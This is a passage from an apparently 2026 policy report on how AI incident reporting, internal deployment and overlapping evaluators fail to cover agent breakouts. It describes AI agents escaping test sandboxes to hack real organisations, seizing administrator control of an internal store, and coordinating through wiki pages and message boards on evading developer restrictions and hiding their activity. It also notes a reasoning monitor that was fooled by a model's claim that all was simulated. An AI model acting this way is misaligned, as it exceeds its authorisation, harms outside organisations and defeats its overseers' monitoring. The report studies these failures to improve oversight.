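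The Commission wanted more information than the notification contained. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, citing Euronews). On 6 November it asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some from the press. Bloomberg's sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, said formal investigations might begin in December or January. They thought the incidents could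 count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which would let the Commission avoid arguing over what a serious incident is.

American federal law offered less. Fischer and Presta found no federal statute that clearly requires companies to report breakouts. The main computer-crime law requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and such a person is hard to identify when an agent acts by itself. Securities rules would have helped only a little even if OpenAI had been a listed company, because disclosure depends on whether an incident matters to the company's own investors, and an attack that hurts a stranger may not.

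On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, nevertheless sued OpenAI over the attack under the state's Unfair Competition Law, and CBS News reports that he also alleged a public nuisance. He wants the court to impose penalties and make OpenAI change its practices (Lecher 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has found. General laws like these can fill part of a mandate gap because they can apply to kinds of events that nobody foresaw. But the Attorney General decides whether to use them, and he can act only on what he knows, and the Hugging Face attack was already well known when he opened his investigation in September.

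New York nearly adopted a wider definition. The RAISE bill that its legislature passed in June 2025 counted a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That definition could plausibly have covered the Hugging Face attack, but the final law uses California's approach. Its 72-hour deadline is shorter than California's but applies only to events that must be reported, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold for reporting.

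### Models used only inside a company

Developers can use a model for months without selling it to anyone. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines *internal deployment* as making a system available only within the organization that built it. It differs from development because the system is already doing useful work. Internal deployment matters for safety because internal models often have fewer restrictions and more access than the models customers use. Staff may use versions that comply with any request, and the model may be able to change experimental code or start training runs, which outside customers could not get it to do.

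Most product regulation starts when a product reaches the market, so it is unclear how much of it applies to AI that a company uses only internally. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and Kwon and Casper read its exemption for scientific research as narrow. But a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble suggests that a model used for purely internal processes may not count as being on the market if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes most of a developer's code might or might not meet those conditions.

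California deals with internal use more directly. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This is an advance, since the state might not otherwise know that a model existed. But the summaries need not include the underlying test data, and nobody independently checks them. The statute also does not define "extensively", which determines when some of the duties on internal use apply. The office has no power to tell a developer to stop using a model. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal proposal, enforcement would begin only when a developer released a system externally.

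Kwon and Casper point out that regulators need information to know whom to oversee, but only oversight could force companies to provide it. Customers, journalists and rival firms can examine a released product, but nobody outside the company can examine an internal one. Regulators in other dangerous industries act before a release. American nuclear inspectors work at the plants, and drug companies submit their trial plans before testing begins. The comparison has limits, because a reactor is a fixed object with known hazards, while developers may change an internal model every week. A month-long approval process would often assess a version that staff had stopped using. That is a good argument against copying the drug regulator, but a poor one against requiring developers to disclose which models they use internally and what access those models have.

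### Open-weight models

The American voluntary testing scheme leaves out *open-weight models*, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download and run them. A practical reason is that early access for officials is most useful when the developer can still restrict the model afterwards, as it can when it runs the model on its own servers. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall the copies, but that also makes a test before release more valuable. The exclusion therefore removes the check where a mistake would be hardest to correct.

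California's law does not cover many of the same models, for another reason. It applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that this threshold excluded the latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, even though American government tests had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those tests also show that the gap is only partial, because officials can download an open-weight model and test it without asking anyone. But there is nobody they could give an order to that would make much difference.

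Responsibility for incidents is even harder to assign. SB 53 puts duties on whoever trained a model or began training it, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*. Suppose a small company downloads an open-weight model, runs it as an agent and discovers that the agent has broken into a supplier's network. The company did not train the model, so the statute does not require it to report the break-in. The model's developer may have to report it but cannot see what happened on the company's computers.

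### The German wiki

Between May and June 2026, AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, and used it as a message board. They exchanged advice on completing tasks, getting around OpenAI's restrictions and hiding what they were doing. When a moderator began deleting pages in June, they made backup pages (Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, drawing on a Reuters investigation). Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the activity in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agents. OpenAI had already known about it for weeks, and acknowledged it on 5 September, after Reuters reported it.

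OpenAI's explanation is unusually informative about how a company decides what to report. In a statement reproduced in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had historically treated *misalignment* (model behaviour that the developer did not intend) largely as a research question. It therefore described such behaviour in research publications and the documents released with new models. It handled the Hugging Face case under its usual procedure for security incidents, and says it told the public the next day. It considered the wiki case similar to examples of misalignment it had already published, and said developers had no clear standard for reporting such events.

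This account is self-serving, since the company was already under pressure over Hugging Face, but it is believable. It also fits the legal definitions. Anyone could edit the wiki, so it is doubtful that editing it was a cyberattack. One academic called the activity a hacking attempt, and OpenAI disagreed. Nobody was hurt, and the property damage was small. California's item on deception comes closest to applying, because the agents discussed how to avoid detection, but somebody would again have to show an increased risk of catastrophe. In Europe, the wiki activity was less clearly reportable than the attack on an American company, even though the site was German and the agents left their messages in public for weeks.

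The EU's developing guidance may not adequately cover events like this. A submission to the Commission, discussed in Tech Policy Press, criticised a draft on serious incidents for concentrating on one agent and one occurrence. A single wiki edit is trivial, so a rule applied to each occurrence separately may miss the much more worrying pattern of thousands of edits in which agents teach each other to evade controls.

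A duty to report the wiki would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack. Reuters says OpenAI's officials learned about the wiki weeks before September, while they were dealing with the attack's aftermath. The better case for a lower reporting threshold comes from OpenAI's statement that before July it had seen, and published, early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways. Any regulator could have read about these signs in the company's technical documents, but because they were published as research findings, no agency had a duty to ask whether OpenAI's test environments were secure.

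### The risk of too many reports

GovAI recommends that reporting rules cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The danger of overload is already a reason to limit what bodies share, and it is greater here because models often behave oddly and evaluators often design tests to make them misbehave. Developers facing penalties might report everything to protect themselves, and an emergency-services office that mostly prepares for fires and earthquakes would have to work out which reports mattered.

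How serious this problem would be depends on what counts as an incident. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had accessed outside organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. A small team could read 80 reports, even if they all arrived in the same month. If developers had to report every attempt by a model to get around a restriction, the total could be thousands of times higher, and the objection would be right. The total also depends on how incidents are counted, since the wiki episode could produce one report or 15,000.

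The best dividing line is therefore probably whether an agent accessed or altered an outsider's system without permission. This would cover Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and Anthropic's three cases. It would also cover the wiki if the rule did not treat permission to edit a site as permission to take it over. Failed attempts inside a test environment could go into a periodic summary. The rule would miss a model that switched off its developer's monitoring but did not access any outside system, so it would need a second trigger for controls that fail inside the company.

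OpenAI has made a narrower proposal. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the state to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face case would qualify, but the wiki probably would not, because it was open to everyone. Even the Medicare portal would be arguable, since the Australian government considered the information not particularly sensitive. The proposal would still improve on present law for tests, where most of the known breakouts happened, but a duty to monitor would not by itself require developers to tell anyone what they found.

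Virkkunen complained in November that she knew too little, which is some evidence that overload is not yet the main problem. She also said that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, and no reporting threshold can fix that. Reports from the people affected might help, and California's system already accepts reports from the public (California Governor's Office, 2025). In the wiki case, the moderator was deleting the agents' pages in June, more than two months before the researchers found them. About half of the usernames referred to OpenAI.

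## When several reviewers miss the same thing

One way to close a mandate gap is to make more than one body responsible for the same matter. Martin Landau, an American political scientist, defended this approach in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) against reformers, who have often called it wasteful. He argued that engineers make reliable machines out of unreliable parts by adding spares, so that a car with two separate brake circuits can still stop when one fails. He wanted public administration to copy this, and he saw the American constitution, with its two legislative chambers and its division of powers, as a redundant design. But his argument depends on the parts failing independently, meaning that one failure does not make another more likely.

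Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) asks whether posting more guards at nuclear sites would make them safer, and gives three reasons why it might not. First, a guard can be the threat, as when two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984, and every added guard raises that risk. Second, guards may pay less attention when they know that others are watching. Third, people who feel well protected may take more risks. Managers launched the space shuttle Challenger in the cold in 1986 partly because they believed that a second rubber seal would hold if the first one failed.

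Sagan's first point applies directly to AI evaluators. Each evaluator that receives a powerful model, often with its safeguards switched off, is one more place where the model can do damage or where thieves can get in. METR (2026), an American evaluator, disclosed that attackers stole a key in March that let them run public AI models at its expense, and that others probed its systems in May. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. OpenAI (2026) reports that in July Britain's AISI found 19 cases in one of its own tests in which models went beyond what the testers had authorised, including two involving OpenAI's model. None of the 19 would have happened without the test. Such risks have to be weighed against what an extra test is likely to find.

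### What a second or third reviewer adds

Suppose each reviewer misses a share *p* of the faults in a model, and *p* is 20%. If three reviewers make their mistakes independently, the probability that they all miss a given fault is *p*³, or 0.8%. This large drop from 20% illustrates Landau's argument.

Now suppose that some of the misses have a shared cause, such as a test environment that all three use. Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants call the shared portion β. A shared cause makes everyone miss the fault at once, with probability β*p*. The remaining misses are still independent, so the chance that all three reviewers miss a fault is approximately

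β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)³

With β at 30%, this is 6% plus 0.27%, or about 6.3%. That is almost eight times the figure for independent reviewers.

| Reviewers | All miss the fault, β = 0 | All miss, β = 10% | All miss, β = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.2% | 8.0% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.6% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.0% | 6.0% |

A second reviewer is worth having even when β is fairly high, since the chance of a miss falls from 20% to 8%. A third reviewer lowers it by less than two percentage points, and adding more reviewers of the same kind can't bring it below 6%. Reducing β from 30% to 10% would do much more. In practice, this means choosing reviewers who use different methods, environments and sources of information.

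Nobody has published a measurement of β for AI evaluators, and the 30% here is only an example. But people who work separately often share more mistakes than you would expect. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986), students at two universities wrote 27 versions of the same program without consulting each other, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some problems are harder than others, and people tend to go wrong in the same places. AI evaluators read the same papers, use many of the same benchmarks and hire from the same small pool of people, so their β is unlikely to be close to zero. A developer could estimate β by planting known faults in a test model and comparing which evaluators find which ones.

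The formula also assumes that the developer will act on a single report. If the developer acts only when at least two of three reviewers report a fault, the chance of failure rises from 0.8% to 10.4%, even if the reviewers are fully independent. Requiring a second report can make sense, though, because more reviewers also produce more false alarms. If three independent reviewers each raise a false alarm 5% of the time, at least one of them will do so 14% of the time.

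### Why everyone may leave the check to someone else

All these figures hold only if the reviewers do the work. When there is misplaced reliance, where a body wrongly counts on another's check, fewer reviewers do the work than the figures include, and no one notices.

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a related problem in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Suppose N bodies would each gain *b* if any of them made a check, and the check costs whoever makes it *c*, which is less than *b*. A body acting alone would certainly check, but when there are several, each would prefer that another do it.

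Let *q* be the probability that any one body leaves the check to the others. A body that checks ends up with *b* − *c*. A body that waits gets *b*, unless the other N − 1 bodies all wait too, so on average it gets *b*(1 − *q*^(N−1)). If waiting were the better choice, more bodies would wait, and if checking were better, more would check. The situation is stable when the two are equal, which happens when *q*^(N−1) = *c*/*b*. The probability that all N bodies wait is then

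*q*^N = (*c*/*b*)^(N/(N−1))

The table shows the results when the check costs a fifth of what it is worth to each body.

| Number of bodies | Chance that a given body checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13.4% |

In this model, the chance that nobody checks rises towards 20% as more bodies join, even if each of them is competent and honest.

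Here, each body would act if it were alone, but doesn't because the others are present. This differs from the regulatory commons that Buzbee described, in which no regulator would act even if it were alone.

The result assumes that the bodies decide without seeing what the others do, that they face the same costs and benefits, and that one check is enough because checks never miss anything. The first assumption is the easiest to change. If the bodies talk, they can agree that one of them will check, and the chance that nobody does falls to zero. A shared list of who has tested what therefore takes very little effort for what it achieves. If costs differ a lot, the body with the lowest cost may be the obvious one to check. If checks are unreliable, as in the previous tables, a second check has some value, so a body has a reason to make one even if another body is already checking. A legal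 duty to check also changes the incentives, though it does not guarantee that anyone will check carefully.

*An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But larger groups were also less likely to have no volunteers at all, which is the opposite of the prediction. So it is reasonable to expect each body to do less when others share its task, but less safe to conclude that adding oversight bodies leaves more checks undone.

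The bodies in Diekmann's model also know that they are taking a risk. Relying on another body by mistake can be worse, because the body doesn't know it is taking one. If all three are sure that somebody else has run a test, the chance that nobody runs it is 100%.

### Wirecard

Wirecard was a German payments company that entered the country's main share index in 2018. It collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in Asian bank accounts probably did not exist.

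Three bodies shared the task of checking Wirecard's accounts. The accounting firm EY audited them every year. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, a private body, examined the published accounts of listed companies, which cooperated voluntarily. BaFin, the financial regulator, could take over an examination if a company refused to cooperate or if BaFin had serious doubts about the panel's work. BaFin asked the panel to examine Wirecard in February 2019, after press reports of fraud. The panel had not finished when the company failed 16 months later.

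In its *Fast Track Peer Review*, the European Securities and Markets Authority (2020) found that BaFin and the panel disagreed about what each should do when there were signs of fraud. The panel's examinations did not properly address the allegations from journalists and whistleblowers, and its staff were not sceptical enough. BaFin could not assess the panel's work thoroughly, so it could not judge whether to take over. Strict confidentiality rules may have stopped the two from sharing what they knew.

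The review did not cover EY, which had already approved the accounts the other two bodies were looking at. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that for more than three years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly about money Wirecard supposedly kept there, and had instead relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee.

The volunteer's dilemma does not explain this very well. Asking a bank whether an account exists takes little effort, and the answer would have been very valuable. If *c*/*b* had been 1%, three bodies would all have left the check undone only 0.1% of the time. A better explanation is that each body had a mistaken or unclear idea of what the others were doing. The check was also decisive once somebody made it. Wirecard filed for insolvency within about a week after two Philippine banks said that documents about the missing money were false.

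Poor coordination was only part of the problem. Wirecard's managers were deceiving everyone, and the European review also questioned BaFin's independence from companies and the German government. But a written record of who had confirmed the bank balances, and how, would have shown that the most important check was missing. Germany made BaFin solely responsible for examining listed companies' accounts from 2022.

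### One evaluator and four developers

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all used Irregular, an Israeli evaluator, for part of their tests of models' hacking ability. Irregular gives a model a fictional organisation to break into and observes how far it gets. Developers run their models without the usual safeguards in these tests to find out what the models can do. The prompts for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models said they had no internet access, but the connection was open, and models from all four developers broke into real organisations. In at least three of these cases, the fictional target shared its name with a real organisation.

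Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection in the test environment to a "misunderstanding" between Anthropic and Irregular. Neither company knew about the connection at the time. The environment was the common cause, but either company could have found the connection by checking the network before the tests or reading the logs more thoroughly. Anthropic later conceded, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment, which another company had built.

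The incidents were rare enough to escape casual checks. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts them at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's first count was six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests. A random 1% sample of those runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance. Irregular also typically delivers results within 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time for close reading.

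### Who told whom

The discovery began on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind a different incident, the Hugging Face attack. Two days later, its competitor Anthropic started searching its own records and stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents. It told Irregular, a supplier it shared with OpenAI, and OpenAI learned of another incident from Irregular. The table combines Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts with press reports by Pardesi and Dey, in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, and Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*.

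| Date (2026) | Who spoke | To whom | About what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July | Anthropic | Irregular and the affected organisations, one of which it could not reach | Three incidents |
| 29 July | Irregular | OpenAI | One incident |
| Late July | Irregular | The other affected developers | Their own incidents |
| 30 July | Anthropic | The public | Three incidents |
| 4 August | OpenAI | The public | One incident |
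| 5 August | Meta | The public | One incident |
| 14 August | Irregular | The public | The name collision and the open connection, with no total |
| 9 September | Anthropic | The public | A fourth incident, from January |
| 18 September | Google | The public, after questions from the press | Break-ins at three companies in May |

Information spread quickly between the companies but slowly outside them. Irregular told OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, but Google's public confirmation came 50 days after Anthropic's. Google had notified the companies its model hacked. It had also informed US federal authorities, according to Origo's Hungarian report *Elszabadult a Google mesterséges intelligenciája, három valódi céget is feltört* (2026), which gives no date. Google told the *Wall Street Journal* that it saw no need for a public statement because the hacks had done no harm and its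 model stopped once it identified the systems as real (Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*).

That is a fair reason not to raise an alarm, particularly since Irregular had already fixed the fault, but it ignores what outsiders could have learned from the case. Constantin points out that four companies losing control of four models would be evidence about what models can do, whereas one faulty environment is mostly evidence about how developers manage a supplier. For seven weeks, people who did not know about Google's involvement had an incomplete list of cases, and some were counting them as separate breakouts.

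Only Irregular could see all the cases together. On 7 August, after it had told the affected developers, including Google, a reporter asked whether any other clients had been affected. A spokesperson declined to "go into further details" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). The silence is understandable, since an evaluator that exposes its clients will soon lose business, but it meant that a supplier's commercial position determined when the public could see the pattern.

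### Where the accounts conflict

Irregular's postmortem of 14 August was inconsistent about which customers had already commented publicly. In the summary, Irregular wrote that it had timed the report to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but further down it mentioned only "some of the relevant parties". The second version was accurate, because Google did not comment publicly for another five weeks. A reader who stopped at the summary would have concluded that three developers were affected.

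Irregular and Anthropic also disagree about how many tests were faulty. Irregular traced the issue to "a single evaluation scenario". Anthropic reported that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and that only one had the name collision. Irregular may have been counting the underlying fault and Anthropic the individual exercises. Anthropic's account is more believable as it stands, because it describes each exercise separately, while Irregular's examines only one closely. The difference matters because a fault in one scenario could be fixed by retiring that scenario, but an open connection behind several scenarios means that every test in the same environment needs checking.

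Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a similar criticism in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident," he said. He also objected that Irregular gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the repairs and offered no way for outsiders to verify them. Irregular did write that it had made sure the victims were told, though it gave no details, so the article is unfair to fault it for not stating whether they had been.

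Nobody has published a total number of incidents, but the developers' disclosures add up to nine (four at Anthropic, three at Google and one each at OpenAI and Meta). There may be fewer than nine victims, because models from several developers attacked the same company in the name-collision case. Irregular described one case in which a model found another site's login details in public, while Google described two. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* appears to attribute the name-collision case to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, but Anthropic attributes it to Opus 4.7. A joint account from the five companies would have settled most of these questions.

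The companies at first agreed that the models themselves were not the main problem. Irregular wrote that the name-collision incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model, Google denied that its model was misaligned, and Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure. Anthropic partly withdrew this view in September. After a longer study, it concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and that Anthropic should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. The open connection was still necessary for the break-ins, but treating it as the whole explanation could have become another shared mistake. Only Anthropic has published the work that would expose that mistake.

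### Searching again

Anthropic's first search also shows how a second look can repeat the error of the first. The company used an AI agent to search the 141,006 runs in which it believed that Claude, its model, could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of runs, including the fourth incident, that turned out to have had internet access too. Anthropic found those runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which it had asked to investigate independently, so METR's involvement helped before its staff had reviewed anything.

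Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or roughly 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The wide search is much stronger evidence than the first search because it did not depend on anyone's belief about which environments were sealed. Its weakness is that Claude was reviewing Claude's conduct. Anthropic tested a separate monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the most worrying incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. The wide search did catch that incident, but Anthropic already knew about it, so the result is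 little help in estimating how many unknown cases the search would have caught.

In October, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions on outside systems, including a false tip to the police about a murder and 20 incomplete visa applications (The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, citing Bloomberg). The company considered these less serious than the earlier incidents, so they do not contradict its September claim, but that claim depends heavily on what Anthropic counts as "similar severity". METR's investigation could test that judgement from outside. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic's research was a separate project, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

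### Different checks instead of more checks

In its test the same month, AISI deliberately gave the models internet access. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour (OpenAI). The Irregular incidents, by contrast, had gone unnoticed since at least January. AISI's monitoring came too late to prevent the unauthorised actions, and one comparison cannot prove much. But traffic monitoring works even when the network is wrongly configured, so monitoring and network isolation are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

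Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to use several layers of protection. They should verify before every test that the environment is sealed, let the model try to escape under close supervision, state in the prompt what is off limits, and run a live monitor that ends the test if the model leaves the permitted area (Anthropic). According to Semafor, Irregular cut off all internet access for the models it tests, although a week later Irregular argued that some tests are unrealistic without internet access.

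Each developer could also hire a different evaluator. This would lower β, but it would make mistakes harder to find and fix across developers. Because the four developers shared a supplier, Anthropic's discovery reached the others within days and one repair protected them all. With four evaluators and four separate mistakes, Anthropic's search would have revealed nothing about the other three. There may also be too few capable evaluators for each developer to have its own, and a less experienced one could easily have a higher *p*.

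Developers can keep most of these advantages by sharing an evaluator while checking its environment themselves. In this case, someone at each developer could have checked simply by trying to open a public website from inside the test before the first run.

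## Findings that do not change decisions

Checking for an open connection helps only if somebody then closes it. A *feedback loop* that works has four steps:

1. The finding reaches someone with the power to act on it.
2. That person decides what to do.
3. Something changes as a result.
4. The finder learns whether the change worked.

The loop from finding to repair to retest can break at any step. A report may reach only staff who have no authority over the system, or someone with authority may read it and keep putting off a decision. A board may order a repair that no team has time to make. Or a developer may repair only the fault the evaluator described, without asking for a retest, and leave a similar fault in place.

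A slow loop has all four steps but finishes after the harm has happened or after the developer has replaced the model. A deadline may fix a slow loop, but it does little for a missing one, in which nobody has the job of reading or answering the finding. From outside, both can look like a considered rejection, in which someone with the power to act understood the finding and decided not to. In that case the loop worked as far as the decision, even if the decision was bad. If nobody can say who decided, when, and why, there was probably no decision.

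### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face on 11 July. The warnings involved Artifactory, a store of software packages that agents could use from inside their test environments. The table is based on the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date (2026) | What staff learned | What happened next | Weak step |
|---|---|---|---|
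| About 26 May | An agent was using a message board in the store, and agents had reached the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board | Reaching someone with power |
| 27 June | Agents were scanning the internal network and using the store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Decision |
| 5–6 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the store | OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the known hole and revoked passwords | Change |
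| 7–8 July | Nothing yet | Tests resumed, and within a day agents had reached the internet again and built a new message board | Check |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several signs. OpenAI concedes in hindsight that some could have led to an earlier response.

The June decision is hard to classify. The on-call staff had investigated and knew about the message board, so this may have been a considered judgement that turned out badly. But if nobody had told them about the internet access in May, they lacked important evidence, and better communication might have changed their advice.

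The July repair was a sensible response to a software flaw, which OpenAI also reported to Artifactory's maker. But the model that did most of the damage had been in training while agents could use the first message board, and rebuilding a server did not change what the model had learned. A check limited to the original flaw would have passed. OpenAI needed to check whether agents could still reach the internet, or one another, by any route.

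OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if the company's monitors raise a severe alert and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The new rule will sometimes interrupt harmless work, which may tempt staff to make the monitors less sensitive. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company also used hindsight from the incident to improve that monitoring, so catching this case is weaker evidence that it would catch a new one.

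### The American testing institute

The link between findings and decisions is harder to trace when different organisations are involved. CAISI, as the US institute was then called, tested Anthropic's blocked model, but the tests seem to have had little influence on the decision to block it. CAISI's head at the time, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But according to Transformer, none of the seven officials Politico listed as taking part in the White House's first discussions about Mythos came from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration the following Monday. The pressure to restore access came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

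Officials may still have read the test results. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was one of the seven, and CAISI belongs to his department, so he could have passed them on. Officials may then have given more weight to matters that a technical test does not cover. Transformer's article argues for a stronger CAISI, so it may overstate how weak the institute was. The best evidence would come from comparing CAISI's findings with officials' decisions, but CAISI no longer publishes its assessments.

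Officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, ordered CAISI to stop publishing, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They said the halt would last while agencies implemented the executive order of 2 June, and CAISI kept testing models internally. The White House finished the executive order's testing framework in early August, and Congress began asking about the halt that month. CAISI was still not publishing in November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), so the original reason no longer explains the halt very well.

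When CAISI published its reports, other researchers, customers and members of Congress could read any that officials ignored and ask why. Without publication, CAISI has influence only if officials choose to consult it, and in June they had little formal reason to. The section on AI threats in a national-security memo that month mentioned security officials but not CAISI.

The institute has also lacked a leader who could press its case. After the White House removed Collin Burns in April, his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, its parent institute, has also been acting director since then.

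CAISI's funding is a separate problem. Its budget has stayed at $10 million for three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A larger budget would pay for more tests and better-paid specialists, which would produce more findings. But nobody in government would be any more obliged to read them, so the extra reports could also go unused.

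### Closer to the White House

Moving CAISI closer to the White House could fix the first step of the loop, because findings can reach decision-makers more directly when the testers work for them. In about April, according to Reuters, Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, to help manage CAISI. Under the October plan, three of its senior officials would report to both men. In November, the Associated Press's sources described a looser arrangement, in which CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

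The two supervisors show why people disagree about the move. Kratsios told a House committee in July that the institute "can certainly benefit from more resources", and a supporter so close to the president is useful to a small agency. Cairncross, however, helped to stop the institute's publications. The move could therefore lead officials to listen to the staff more, but also end what remained of the staff's ability to inform anyone outside the government.

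Testers' independence matters because a tester who finds that a model is dangerous may soften the report if they expect to be overruled by a supervisor who wants the model released. This is worse than an actual overruling, which leaves a decision on record that others can later examine. Publishing the findings, even after a delay and with dangerous details removed, would make such softening easier to detect. So would keeping the original test results where Congress or an inspector general could see them.

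It is too early to say which effect will be larger. The April invitation came before the halt in publishing and the decision on Mythos and Fable, so closer supervision had not obviously given CAISI more influence by the summer. But that invitation asked two officials to help manage CAISI, which is different from moving its leaders into their offices.

### What the British institute does differently

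The example of Britain's AISI, which has no power over developers either, suggests that closeness to political leaders can work. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, so someone who works on the tests can explain them directly to the head of government. Its interim director, appointed in September 2025, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency (Transformer). AISI also continues to publish reports, including one on an incident in which agents misbehaved in its own cyber test.

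The comparison cannot establish why AISI is influential. AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and several times its funding, so it may be influential because it finds more. A British prime minister also has less reason than an American president to protect American developers.

System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, are another place to look for signs that findings influence developers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards credit AISI with several findings, which is good evidence that its work reaches the developers. They credit CAISI with none, but this is weaker evidence that its work doesn't reach them, because CAISI may have shared findings on condition that they stay private. A card that lists a vulnerability doesn't establish that the developer fixed it unless the card also states what the developer changed and whether AISI then repeated the attack.

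CAISI's findings have led to product changes. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI described two security holes that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. Combined with another attack, they let an intruder take control about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. It acted quickly because CAISI reported to the company that could make the repair, the repair took little work, and OpenAI wanted it. None of these conditions holds when a finding suggests delaying a profitable model.

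### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI gave outsiders much deeper access after the Hugging Face attack. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another American safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and described what they saw in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They worked with about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, and answers from nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

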